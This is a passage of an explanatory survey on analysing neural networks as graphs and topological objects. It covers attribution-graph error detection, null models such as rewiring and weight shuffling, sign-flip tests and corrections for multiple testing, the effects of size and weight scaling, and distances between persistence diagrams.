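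The edges are also only estimates of influence in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the estimated influence of one feature on another with the effect of switching the first feature off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. For three image generators, *DifFRACT* (2026) reports median rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.69 in a similar test. These correlations are high enough to find candidates for an experiment, but a statistic that depends on many small edges may be very noisy.

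The choice of token can change which computation the graph describes. Zhao and colleagues built their graphs at the end of a step, after the model had written its result. If the model has just written "7 × 14 = 98" when it should have added, the graph traces how it chooses the token after 98. The classifier might therefore detect the model's response to a mistake it has already written. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step instead, the AUROC fell from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and from 75.87 to 68.66 on Boolean logic, but hardly changed on word problems. The arithmetic score is still high for a prediction made before the step begins, though some of it may come from recognizing hard problems, where mistakes are more common.

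### Changing the network to test the graph

If a graph shows what causes an error, changing the right node should correct it. Zhao and colleagues gave the model the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the sum by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added the 7 before multiplying and correctly got 147. In a second case, they corrected an error by strengthening a multiplication feature.

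These experiments show that the two features affected the answers. They don't show how often such a correction works, or whether changing some other active feature would have worked too. They also provide little evidence about the graph's shape, because the researchers changed one feature's activation, not the graph's density or path lengths. The same limits apply to He and colleagues' main example, in which they suppressed one feature and the model corrected a line that could have made a search program run forever.

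*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tried a broader intervention on questions that a model answers with the help of retrieved documents. The nodes in its graphs are tokens at each layer. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths, denser connections and less dependence on a single central node. A neural network trained on the graphs recognized correct answers about 11.5% more accurately than the model did when asked whether its own answer was right. The paper tested no other baseline, such as a classifier that used only the length of the text, although a longer answer produces more nodes and allows longer paths.

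Guo and colleagues also found that, in wrong answers, less influence flowed among the words of the question and more flowed from the question to material copied from the documents. So in the early layers they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the documents, and in later layers they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This is useful evidence about where the model should attend, but the researchers chose the intervention after analysing the same questions, and they didn't try other changes to attention of the same size. They also didn't test path length or density.

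An intervention can test structure more directly if the graph predicts that one part will change while another stays the same. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues' graph shows one set of paths for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. When they reversed the activity of the features that represent a number ending in 6, the features for the sum's last digit weakened, those for its approximate size remained mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if the paths are largely separate. The new digit matches 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the graph predicted which part of the answer would change better than it predicted the new digit.

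## Choosing a random comparison and a simple baseline

Researchers can switch off a single feature in a network, but they can't change the network's modularity or number of loops without changing much else. They usually test whether such a summary is meaningful by comparing the network with a null model, a set of randomised networks that keep some of its properties. If the real network's value differs clearly from the randomised ones, the shared properties alone can't explain it.

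| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The architecture and the usual random start | The architecture alone |
| Random weights matched to each layer | Also the average and spread of each layer's weights | The size of the weights |
| Weights shuffled within each layer | The exact set of weights in each layer | A few very large weights |
| Rewiring that preserves degrees | The number of edges at every node | A few well-connected nodes |
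| Random data with the same correlations | How strong the similarities are | The extra triangles in similarity graphs |
| Training on random labels | The architecture, images and training procedure | Training itself, with nothing to learn about the images |

The list runs roughly from least to most strict, but the choice also depends on the type of graph. Rewiring suits sparse graphs, and matched correlations suit functional graphs.

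### Untrained and shuffled networks

Even the weakest comparison can overturn a result. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) built simplicial complexes from tests of influence between neurons. A group of neurons could form a filled piece with another neuron if gradually changing the input to suppress the group significantly changed that neuron. The networks had seven or eight middle neurons and sorted points in a plane into four quadrants. Complexes from two trained networks had up to 365 pieces and reached dimension four, while those from networks Bleher designed by hand had at most 23 pieces and never went above dimension two.

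Untrained networks had complexes of similar size to those of trained networks, so training may not have created as much higher-dimensional structure as it seemed to. In one of the two designs, five of the 12 untrained complexes were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant. Dimension four was more common after training (four of eight complexes, compared with three of 24), but those eight complexes came from only two networks.

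*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing any finding about a trained network with the same analysis of a randomised one. (The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish.) It also calls this comparison a low bar. Training changes the sizes of the weights, so a trained network will differ from an untrained one on many measures that don't depend on how the weights are arranged.

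*Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks* (Wendin, Larsson and Altafini, 2025) uses several null models side by side. It measures frustration, which is defined by labelling each neuron + or −. A weight fits if it is positive and joins neurons with the same label, or negative and joins neurons with different labels. Frustration is the share of the total absolute weight that doesn't fit, under the labelling that makes this share smallest. For example, if neurons A and B both feed P and Q, with three weights of 1 and one of −1, every labelling leaves at least one weight that doesn't fit. The best labelling leaves exactly one, so the frustration is 1/4.

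Seven published image classifiers had a frustration of around 0.4, compared with about 0.5 when the researchers replaced the trained weights with new random initial values. Shuffling the trained weights mostly gave values in between, which were lower when weights were shuffled within each layer than across all layers. Part of the drop from 0.5 therefore doesn't depend on each weight's position in the network.

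Wendin and colleagues don't settle the reason, but it may be an imbalance of signs. If negative weights make up 60% of a layer's total, labelling all the neurons on one side + and those on the other − leaves only 40% that doesn't fit the labels, however the weights are arranged. Shuffling within a layer preserves this imbalance, while redrawing the weights removes it. Someone who had compared the classifiers only with untrained networks would have attributed the whole difference to the arrangement of the weights.

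### Three loops and two blank pixels

Whether a network looks unusual can depend on the null model it is compared with. Suppose a layer connects four pixels, A to D, to four neurons, and pruning removes half of its 16 weights. C and D are black in every image, so their weights shrink during training and pruning removes them all, leaving the eight weights from A and B. The graph has eight edges, eight nodes and three components (C, D and everything else), so it has 8 − 8 + 3 = 3 independent loops.

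There are 12,870 ways to place eight edges between four pixels and four neurons, and only 156 of them give three loops or more. Compared with shuffles of the layer, the number of loops has a p-value of 156/12,870, or 0.012. (A p-value is the probability that the null model gives a result at least as extreme as the real one.)

Rewiring that preserves degrees leads to the opposite conclusion. A and B must keep four edges each and C and D none, so only one graph is possible, and it has three loops. The network learned that C and D carry no information, but the number of edges at each pixel already shows this. Something similar may explain why shuffling changed neural persistence mainly in the layers that take pixels as input.

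### Rewiring

To rewire a directed graph, the computer picks two edges, a→b and c→d, and replaces them with a→d and c→b. Every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges. After enough swaps, little else of the graph's original structure remains.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, used this method to check an apparent advantage of biological wiring. The network had the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system, with 45,669 nodes and about 1.5 million edges, and it learned to detect the direction of movement in a simple scene. After five training steps, the random graphs differed from the fly's wiring as follows:

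| Starting weights | What the random graph kept | Extra loss | Extra activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on the fly's wiring | Number of edges | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| The same random start for both | Number of edges | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| The same random start for both | Degree of every node | 0.002 | −0.011 |

In the first row, the fly's wiring looks much better, with a loss of 0.514 against 0.698. Nearly all of this advantage came from the starting weights, which earlier training had adapted to the fly's wiring. A small difference in activity remained, but it disappeared once the random graphs had the same degrees as the fly's wiring.

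That last step is weaker evidence than it looks. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in each rewired graph, which left about 70% of the edges in place. The null model therefore kept most of the wiring of the fly's visual system and could hardly have performed very differently. The comparisons also cover only the first five or ten training steps.

Rewiring a→b and c→d into a→d and c→b does nothing in a fully connected layer, because those edges already exist. The null model has to preserve each neuron's strength, the total weight of its edges, while moving the weights around. In *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues (2024) first rewire the edges, then exchange the weights of randomly chosen pairs of edges. They keep every exchange that brings the strengths closer to their original values, and some that don't, so that the search doesn't get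 stuck. For a fully connected layer, one could shuffle the weights instead of rewiring the edges, then make the same exchanges.

A stricter null model can make a result significant when a looser one does not. Milisav and colleagues looked for rich clubs, which are groups of well-connected nodes with unusually strong connections to one another. In one of their two brain-scan datasets, they found a significant rich club only when the null model preserved node strengths as well as degrees. They suggest that ordinary rewiring gives well-connected nodes too much weight, which makes the real connections among them look weak by comparison.

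### Random data for similarity graphs

A null model for a functional graph needs to keep the extra triangles that similarity creates. When Hosseini and Kesler compared leukaemia survivors with healthy people, they divided each group's clustering coefficient by its value in three kinds of random graph, then tested whether the groups differed:

| Null model | What it fails to keep | p-value for the group difference |
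|---|---|---|
| Rewired edges | The triangles that correlations imply | 0.046 |
| Random correlation tables with a matching distribution | The degrees | 0.151 |
| Volumes shuffled within each person | The strength of the correlations | 0.371 |

Clustering was higher in the healthy group under all three null models, but a researcher who tried only rewiring would have reported a significant difference. Without a null model the p-value was 0.164, so the significance came from dividing by the null model's value. The direction of some path length differences depended on the null model, but none of the differences came close to significance.

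Hosseini and Kesler conclude that there is no gold standard, because no available method keeps both the correlations and the degrees.

### Null models and baselines

Comparing a network with a null model shows whether it has more structure than expected by chance. It doesn't show whether that structure adds information beyond simpler measurements, such as the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), the variance, the singular values or the loss. To test this, researchers compare the new summary with a baseline of simple measurements on the same task.

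A summary can pass one test and fail the other. Shuffling the weights does not change their norm, so the norm cannot distinguish trained weights from shuffled ones, but it may still predict how a network was trained. The three loops in the pruned layer do distinguish it from shuffled versions, but they add no information beyond the number of blank pixels.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* describes what happens when researchers skip the second test. They compare a new idea with a null model that omits something already known, the idea passes easily, and they report the old fact under a new name. In the paper's deliberately absurd example, someone measures how closely a brain resembles the universe. The brain would score higher than any null model that omitted the known structure of neural circuits, since that structure probably produces the resemblance. The paper estimates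 that this problem has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade. It recommends including all important existing knowledge in the null model, which then also serves as a baseline.

### Fifteen networks on Fashion-MNIST

*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, the experiment with scrambled labels, has both a strict null model and a baseline. For each of five seeds, Gogulapati trained three networks from the same initial weights on the same images in the same order for 100 epochs. The networks differed only in their labels, which were correct, scrambled once, or scrambled again at every epoch. Scrambling did not change the number of images in each class.

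The networks with correct labels recognized 89% of new images. Those with fixed scrambled labels did no better than guessing on new images, but they memorized 68% of their own labels. Those with changing labels learned nothing. Any structure found only with correct labels can't come from the architecture, the images or training alone. It could still come from fitting the labels better, because the networks with fixed scrambled labels didn't fully memorize theirs.

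The main measure was the total lifetime of the loops among the third layer's incoming weights, with each neuron's weights scaled to length 1. Its average over 22 checkpoints, adjusted for their uneven spacing, was 4.36 with correct labels, 2.74 with fixed scrambled labels and 2.58 with changing ones. The differences between correct and fixed scrambled labels for the five seeds were 1.31, 1.99, 1.54, 1.68 and 1.57.

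Gogulapati used a sign-flip test. If the labels had no effect, each of these five differences could equally well have been negative, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sign patterns. Only two patterns, all positive and all negative, have an average as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with five differences, however large they are, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

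An ordinary t-test on the same numbers gives a p-value of about 0.0001, but it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and five values are too few to check that. Still, the differences are large and vary little between seeds, so the effect is probably real for this network and dataset. The lack of significance in the earlier test is better explained by that test's limitations than by the absence of an effect.

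### Counting the seeds and the tests

The experiment produced 3,300 weight clouds from 15 networks, 22 checkpoints, five layers and two versions of the weights, but it has only five independent repetitions. Successive checkpoints come from the same run, so they resemble each other regardless of the labels. If an analyst counted the 21 checkpoints after the start as separate trials, the five pairs would become 105, and the lowest possible p-value would fall from 0.0625 to about 5 × 10⁻³².

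The study of frustration reports p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰ because Wendin and colleagues ran their search for the best labelling 80 times on each classifier and compared the results with 80 randomised copies. This is convincing evidence that a particular classifier differs from its own shuffles. For a claim about training in general, the sample size is the number of trained networks, which was seven. All seven agreed, which would give a sign-flip p-value of 2/128, or 0.016, if the networks were independent, but two of the designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, appear twice. Adding more shuffles wouldn't strengthen the general claim, because it would only measure the null model more precisely.

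The number of tests also matters. Five layers, two versions of the weights and two dimensions give 20 ways to compare the same two sets of networks. If 20 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Trying ten graph density thresholds and reporting the best result also counts as running ten tests.

Gogulapati planned seven tests and corrected their p-values with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next by six and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. The differences between correct labels and each of the two kinds of scrambled labels had p-values of 0.0625, which the correction raised to 0.4375.

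Fixing the main measure beforehand keeps this correction valid. Gogulapati specified the third layer in the experiment's configuration instead of picking it from the plots, but didn't register the plan publicly. The choice mattered because a researcher who picked a layer after seeing the results could have supported either conclusion. In the fourth layer, the averages for correct and fixed scrambled labels were almost equal, at 5.22 and 5.13. By the last checkpoint, that layer's loops lasted longer in total with scrambled labels (6.03) than with correct ones (4.62).

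### What the loops add

The baseline's 94 numbers included the three largest singular values, which measure how far a cloud of weights extends in perpendicular directions. The baseline also included the effective rank, which combines the singular values into a single number, exp(−Σ q log q), where q is each singular value's share of the total. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give 1.75.

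The classifier identified the type of labels correctly 60.0% of the time with topology, 66.7% with the baseline and 60.0% with both. The gap amounts to a single network and is unstable, since the baseline's accuracy ranged from 33% to 100% depending on which seed was held out. The test also put topology at a disadvantage, because the classifier had to learn from 12 networks at a time with 1,090 topological numbers for each. That many extra numbers can easily keep a classifier from finding a useful one, so the loops may still contain additional information.

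At the end of training, the effective rank of the third layer was 110.8 with correct labels and about 119 with either kind of scrambled labels, and it varied by only about 0.5 between seeds. The total lifetime of the loops was 4.38 with correct labels and 2.76 and 2.35 with the two kinds of scrambled labels, and it varied by about 0.4 between seeds. Effective rank, the simpler measure, therefore separates correct from scrambled labels more clearly. The difference in loops may be real but still be a by-product of the weights using fewer directions when the labels are correct. Comparing each cloud with random clouds that have the same singular values would test this, but Gogulapati did not make that comparison.

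### How many pairs would be enough

With n pairs that all differ in the same direction, the lowest possible p-value in a sign-flip test is 2/2ⁿ:

| Pairs | Lowest p-value, one test | Corrected for seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| 6 | 0.0313 | 0.2188 |
| 7 | 0.0156 | 0.1094 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.0547 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 0.0273 |

A single test planned in advance would need at least six pairs, or five if the researcher had also predicted the direction, because only one of the 32 patterns would then count. The strongest result among seven tests would need at least nine. If one pair went slightly the other way, the lowest possible p-value would double, and the seven tests would need ten pairs.

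Detecting small effects takes many more seeds. The difference between fixed and changing scrambled labels averaged 0.17, but it was positive for three seeds and negative for two, so five seeds are too few to tell whether the difference is real. Running more seeds wouldn't show whether the main result holds for another architecture or dataset.

Training all 15 of these small networks took 44 minutes on one graphics card, so four more seeds, with three networks each, would have taken only about 35 minutes.

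## Comparing networks of different size, scale and architecture

Two separately trained networks may differ in size, weight scale and even what their nodes represent, whereas a null model has the same size as the network it randomises. Any of these differences can change a graph measure or a persistence diagram, so the effect of a wide layer or a single large weight can look like a difference in what the networks have learned.

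### More nodes, a higher index

Van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010), in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, computed the small-world index of the same anatomical data at two resolutions. The index was 7.84 with the brain divided into 998 regions and 1.84 with those regions merged into 66 areas.

Part of such a gap can come from the correction for chance, which can introduce a size effect that the raw measure doesn't have. In a ring of 100 nodes where each node has edges to its ten nearest neighbours, the clustering coefficient is 0.67. It is also 0.67 in a ring of 1,000 nodes built the same way. In a random graph, however, the chance that two neighbours of a node are connected is the density, which falls from 0.10 for 100 nodes to 0.01 for 1,000. Dividing the coefficient by this random value gives 6.6 for the small ring and 67 for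 the large one.

Keeping the density fixed works better. If each node in the large ring has 100 neighbours instead of ten, the clustering coefficient is 0.74, the random value is 0.10 and the ratio is 7.4. In simulations, van Wijk and colleagues found that a fixed density made clustering and path length much less sensitive to size, but the number of hubs and the largest degree still grew with the graph. A fixed density also fills a weakly connected graph with noise, as described earlier. A fixed cut-off avoids that, but the graphs differ in their number of edges, which changes the measures too. Weighted graphs need no cut-off, but differences in total weight affect their measures in much the same way.

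Huang and colleagues kept 25% of the possible edges in every language model they compared, so the random clustering coefficient should be roughly 0.25 whether a model has 512 attention heads or 1,600. The larger models' higher index is therefore unlikely to come from this size effect, although it could still come from stronger correlations among their heads.

Van Wijk and colleagues tried to estimate and subtract the effect of size by fitting a standard model of small-world graphs, in which a share of a ring's edges lead to random nodes. The best-fitting share was 27% for the 998-node graph and 13% for the 66-node graph, so no single model described both. With either share, size alone did not explain the whole gap between 7.84 and 1.84. Trimming the larger graph can also bias the comparison, because removing edges at random made a small-world graph look more random.

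The safest comparison uses graphs with the same number of nodes and the same density, and repeats the analysis at several densities. For layered networks, the number of layers should also match, because depth alone can lower the n-cut.

### One large weight

Dividing every weight by the largest in the network lets one outlier move nearly the whole persistence diagram. In the filtration that Pérez-Fernández and colleagues use, an edge of weight 0.4 enters at 0.2 if the largest weight is 0.5. If one other weight grows to 2.0, the same edge enters at 0.8, and two almost identical networks look far apart.

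One can instead divide by a high percentile, which a few extreme weights barely affect, or standardize each layer separately, as deep graph persistence does. Replacing the weights with their ranks goes further, because an edge stronger than 90% of the others is then always added to the filtration after a tenth of the edges, whatever the largest weight is. Ranks discard the spread of the weights, which is an advantage when studying their arrangement.

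Neural persistence also depends on layer size, even after the score is divided by its highest possible value. Girrbach and colleagues drew random weights from several distributions, and for each distribution the normalised score fell as the layer grew.

The more edges a neuron has, the stronger its strongest edge is likely to be, and the earlier it joins the rest of the layer. If the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the strongest of a neuron's 50 weights averages 0.98, and the strongest of 500 averages 0.998. The normalised score is roughly 0.1 for a 50 × 50 layer and 0.03 for a 500 × 500 layer, although both are equally random. The highest possible value is a poor basis for normalising because a layer reaches it only when all its weights but one are zero. It would be better to compare each layer with random layers of the same shape.

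### Ten times in, a tenth out

The small layer from the explanation of the n-cut shows how much rescaling a single ReLU neuron can matter. Its edges E–G and F–H have weight 0.9, and E–H and F–G have weight 0.1. Suppose G and H each feed an output with weight 0.5, and there are no biases.

Now multiply G's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. If both inputs are 1, G's activation rises from 1 to 10, but its outgoing weight is now 0.05, so it still contributes 0.5. The same holds for every input, because ReLU turns ten times a number into ten times the result. The summaries of the first layer nevertheless change:

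| Summary of the first layer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| n-cut of the split into E, G and F, H | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Modularity Q of the same split | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Neural persistence (p = 2, without the added 1) | 0.89 | 1.26 |

The layer looks far less modular after the change, and a larger factor would change the values further. The trick doesn't work with tanh, because tanh compresses large summed inputs.

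Swapping G and H, along with their weights, only relabels the graph, so all three values stay the same. An entry-by-entry comparison of the weight tables, however, would show a difference of 0.8 in every position of the first layer. Van Wijk and colleagues describe a distance between graphs that avoids this by using the numbering with the fewest mismatches, but a layer of 512 neurons has too many possible orderings to try them all.

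| Summary | After relabelling neurons | After rescaling one ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-by-entry difference between weights | Changes | Changes |
| n-cut, Q, neural persistence and diagrams of the weight graph | Same | Changes |
| Cloud of incoming weights, each point scaled to length 1 | Same | Same in that layer, changes in the next |
| Activation graph | Same | Edges into the neuron change, edges out of it don't |
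| Distances between inputs, measured from activations | Same | Changes |
| Functional graph built from correlations | Same | Same |
| Activation times gradient, as a neuron's importance | Same | Same |
| Betti numbers of the wiring without weights | Same | Same |

The last row shows that surviving both changes isn't enough, since those Betti numbers contain nothing the network has learned.

Canonical scaling removes the ambiguity by choosing one version of each network. Starting with the first layer, one divides each ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by the Euclidean length of its incoming weight vector, then multiplies its outgoing weights by the same number. For G, that length is 0.906 in the original network and 9.06 in the rescaled one. Both versions end up with incoming weights of 0.994 and 0.110 and an outgoing weight of 0.453. Scaling each layer's weights to length 1 without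 multiplying the outgoing weights would leave the two versions with different weights in the next layer and change the function the network computes.

This makes a summary repeatable, but the choice of version is still a convention. One could instead scale each neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. This gives the smallest sum of squared weights, so an L2 penalty favours it. The two conventions can give different n-cuts, and the network's function doesn't determine which is right. Transformers have further symmetries that scaling single neurons doesn't remove.

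### The distance between two diagrams

Persistence diagrams are lists of points, so comparing two of them means deciding which points correspond. A matching pairs each point with a point in the other diagram or with the diagonal, where birth equals death. The distance between paired points is the larger of their differences in birth and death, which is half the point's lifetime when it is paired with the diagonal. The bottleneck distance is the largest of these distances, under the matching that makes the largest as small as possible. The p-Wasserstein distance combines all the pair distances d as (Σ dᵖ)^(1/p), under the matching that minimizes this value.

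Suppose one diagram has loops (1, 3) and (2, 2.2), and the other has only (1.2, 2.9). The best matching takes the long loop in the first diagram to the loop in the second, 0.2 away, and the short loop to the diagonal, 0.1 away. The bottleneck distance is 0.2 and the 1-Wasserstein distance is 0.3. If the first diagram had 100 copies of the short loop, the bottleneck distance would still be 0.2, but the 1-Wasserstein distance would be 10.2. A Wasserstein distance between a large network and a small one can therefore come mostly from the large network's extra short intervals.

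Matching is slow for large diagrams, so researchers often turn each diagram into a curve or an image first and compare those. These are called vectorised diagrams, and Pérez-Fernández and colleagues used three kinds. The first two replace each interval with a triangular peak half as high as the interval is long:

- A persistence landscape records the highest peak at each threshold, then the second highest, and so on.
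- A silhouette is a weighted average of all the peaks, usually with more weight on the longer intervals.
- A heat map starts with a unit of heat at each point of the diagram and lets it spread for a fixed time. It also subtracts a mirror image, so that points near the diagonal almost cancel out.

The silhouette and the heat map of a persistence diagram respond differently to the number of points in it. If every point appeared ten times instead of once, the silhouette would be the same, because it is an average, but the values in the heat map would be ten times as large.

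The stability theorem guarantees that a small change in the weights moves the diagram only slightly, but large changes can also leave the diagram unchanged. In the earlier example of neural persistence, a layer with two inputs and three outputs had the weights 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The 720 possible arrangements of these weights produce only two diagrams. In 576 of them, components merge at 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and loops appear at 0.2 and 0.1. In the other 144, the last merger comes at 0.2, and the loops appear at 0.3 and 0.1. Excluding relabelled copies, 48 different layers share the first diagram and 12 share the second.

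*A Mathematical Framework for EEG Functional Connectivity* (Panachakel, 2026) gives a general way to tell whether one measure determines another, though it was developed for recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The set of all states that produce a given value of a measure is called a fibre. That value determines a second measure only if the second measure is the same throughout the fibre, so two states that differ on it are enough to show that it isn't determined. The 576 arrangements include both the layer with two modules and the layer with one dominant input, whose n-cuts differ, so the diagram doesn't determine the n-cut. Reporting the n-cut as well would narrow the set of possible layers, but many would remain. The signs of their weights could also differ, so the layers could compute different functions.

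### Whether the distance follows the task or the size

Pérez-Fernández and colleagues wanted a distance that would be small for any two networks trained on the same problem, whatever their architecture. They trained plain layered networks on five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, news articles on 46 topics, and text in seven languages. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, all networks trained on the same dataset took their input from the same fixed convolutional layers.

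The base network had two layers of 512 neurons. The researchers varied the width (128 to 1,024), the number of layers (2 to 10) and the number of classes, one at a time. As a control, they shuffled the order of the inputs in five ways. They trained every version from five seeds. Each diagram had about a million intervals, so they dropped intervals shorter than 0.01 and used vectorised diagrams. The table gives the average distance between networks within each group, normalised separately for each dataset.

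| Dataset | Heat: width | Heat: classes | Heat: input order | Silhouette: width | Silhouette: classes | Silhouette: input order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Languages | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| News | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

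The heat distance evidently follows a network's size more than its task. Networks of different widths solve the same task, so a distance that followed the task should be about as small for them as for the control, but the heat distance is 17 to 24 times as large. Width also affects it more than the number of classes does on all five datasets, even though a network that only has to tell two digits apart has a different task. The silhouette does better, since the number of classes affects it more than width does on four of the five datasets, but it still rises with width.

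Shuffling the inputs is a limited control, because a persistence diagram ignores how they are numbered and so can change only through the randomness of training. The small distances therefore mainly show that networks with the same design and task end up with similar diagrams. They are still useful as a noise level for judging the other distances. The landscape fails by this standard, because its distances were larger for input order than for width on Fashion-MNIST (0.36 against 0.30) and CIFAR-10 (0.31 against 0.19). Pérez-Fernández and colleagues also found it unhelpful.

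They report that their method beats two baselines, both of which subtract one network's weight table from the other's and measure the size of the difference. These baselines compare neurons with the same number, so they were bound to find large differences between shuffled networks. Comparing the sorted weights would have been a stronger baseline. Because loops in a layered graph never fill, the diagram is close to a list of all the weights, each divided by the largest, so the distances between diagrams may reflect little more than the distribution of weight sizes.

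The best evidence that the task has an effect comes from comparing datasets. When measured with the silhouette, the control networks for each dataset were closer to one another than to those for the other datasets. But the datasets also differ in their inputs and number of classes, and some networks take fixed convolutional features as input while others take raw data. A clearer test would be to train identical networks on images of the same size with different labels, as was done in the experiment with scrambled labels.

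### Attention heads beside brain networks

Some studies compare graphs whose nodes have nothing in common. In *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 62,480 attention heads from 151 transformers with seven networks in the human brain, such as the visual network. In the brain graphs, the nodes are regions and the edges are correlations in their activity, averaged over scans of 1,042 resting people. In a head's graph, the nodes are positions in a text or an image, and the edges show how strongly the head attends from one position to another when it receives information about positions but no words or pictures.

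The researchers described each graph by its clustering coefficient, modularity, average path length, global efficiency and the spread of its degrees. They standardized these five measures and compared heads with brain networks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and −1 when they are exactly opposite. They sorted the heads into four clusters by similarity to the brain networks. In language models, between 53% and 89% of the heads fell into the cluster most similar to the brain networks.

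Chen and colleagues found that their five measures were not independent. Across all the heads, the pairwise rank correlations between clustering, efficiency and path length were all stronger than 0.7 in absolute value. Cosine similarity therefore counts nearly the same property three times. Suppose a head and a brain network have the same values on those three measures and opposite values on the other two, with every standardized value either 1 or −1. Their similarity is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. If the three related measures counted as one, it would be (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33, and the head would look unlike the brain network.

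Graph size may also explain some of the difference between language and vision models, because the language graphs have 50 nodes and the image graphs have 197. It can't explain all of it, since in one group of models that handle both text and images, 97% of the vision heads also fell into the most similar cluster. Chen and colleagues also built a version of the measures that compares each head's graph with random graphs of the same size and density, which is the right kind of correction. In a separate check, the similarities were higher than those with randomised brain graphs. A comparison with an untrained transformer would also show how much of the similarity comes from training.

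Their score for a whole model has a simpler flaw. It sums the values for all heads instead of averaging them, and most of the models had negative scores. If the heads average −0.5, a model with 144 heads scores −72 and a model with 36 heads scores −18, although their heads are equally similar to the brain on average. Among 30 vision models, the correlation between this score and ImageNet accuracy was 0.27, which was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that 30 models are too few to establish whether the two are related, and using a sum makes the result harder to interpret.

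Chen and colleagues state that two networks can have identical values on all these measures and still perform completely different computations. The statistical resemblance they found could suggest hypotheses about transformers, but it doesn't show that an attention head works like a part of the brain.

### Comparing how two networks arrange the same inputs

Two networks of any size are easier to compare if both process the same inputs. For n inputs, each network gives an n × n table of distances between activations, however many neurons it has. Representation topology divergence, introduced by Barannikov and colleagues, compares these tables and relies on each row referring to the same input in both.

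*Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) describes a fast version that considers only how components merge. For each pair of inputs, this version records the smaller of the two networks' distances in a third table. It then subtracts the total length of that table's minimum spanning tree from the total length of one network's minimum spanning tree.

Suppose the first network places inputs a and b 1 unit apart, c and d 1 unit apart, and every other pair 4 units apart. The second network instead places a and c 1 unit apart, b and d 1 unit apart, and every other pair 4 units apart. In both networks the components merge at 1, 1 and 4, so the persistence diagrams for components are identical even though the networks group the inputs differently. The first network's tree has length 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. In the table of smaller distances, a–b, c–d, a–c and b–d are all 1, so its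 tree has length 3. The divergence is therefore 6 − 3 = 3, which reflects the difference in grouping.

The full version applies persistent homology to a larger table built from the same distances, so it can also detect differences in loops. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to divide each network's distances by their 90th percentile, compute the divergence for ten random samples of 500 inputs and average the results. A divergence of zero means the two arrangements are equivalent by this measure.

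The result depends on the direction of the comparison. If the second network placed all four inputs 1 unit apart, the fast version would give 6 − 3 = 3 starting from the first network and 3 − 3 = 0 starting from the second. The usual remedy is to average the results from both directions. Wang and Hu instead compare the table of smaller distances with a table of the larger ones, which gives the same value in either direction. In the example with two different groupings, that value is 12 − 3 = 9.

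Scale and sample size are harder to deal with. The divergence has no upper limit, it grows with the number of inputs, and a few outlying inputs can account for much of the total. A value of 20 from one study and 40 from another may not show which pair of networks is more alike. Dividing by a percentile helps only partly. Wang and Hu therefore propose a second measure, which uses a rank correlation to compare the order in which inputs merge in the two networks, so it always lies between −1 and 1. Doubling every distance doesn't change this measure, but rescaling a single ReLU neuron can, because one neuron with very large activations can dominate the distances between inputs.

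In Wang and Hu's experiments, their measures detected changes in convolutional networks that geometric measures missed. The measures also recovered relationships between language models that descend from one another. Wang and Hu recommend using them alongside centered kernel alignment, a common geometric measure that compares tables of similarities between inputs. Ballester and colleagues want more study of whether a higher value of the original divergence goes with more disagreement between two networks' predictions.

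The *ReSi* benchmark (2024) tests 24 similarity measures on sets of models whose true similarity the researchers could establish in advance. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) used this benchmark to test new measures based on diffusion, with 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. For each setting, it ranked all 45 pairs of ten trained networks by similarity and compared the ranking with differences in their accuracy or outputs. The paper describes how well similarity measures perform as very task-dependent. A topological or geometric measure that works well for image classifiers may therefore do poorly on language models.

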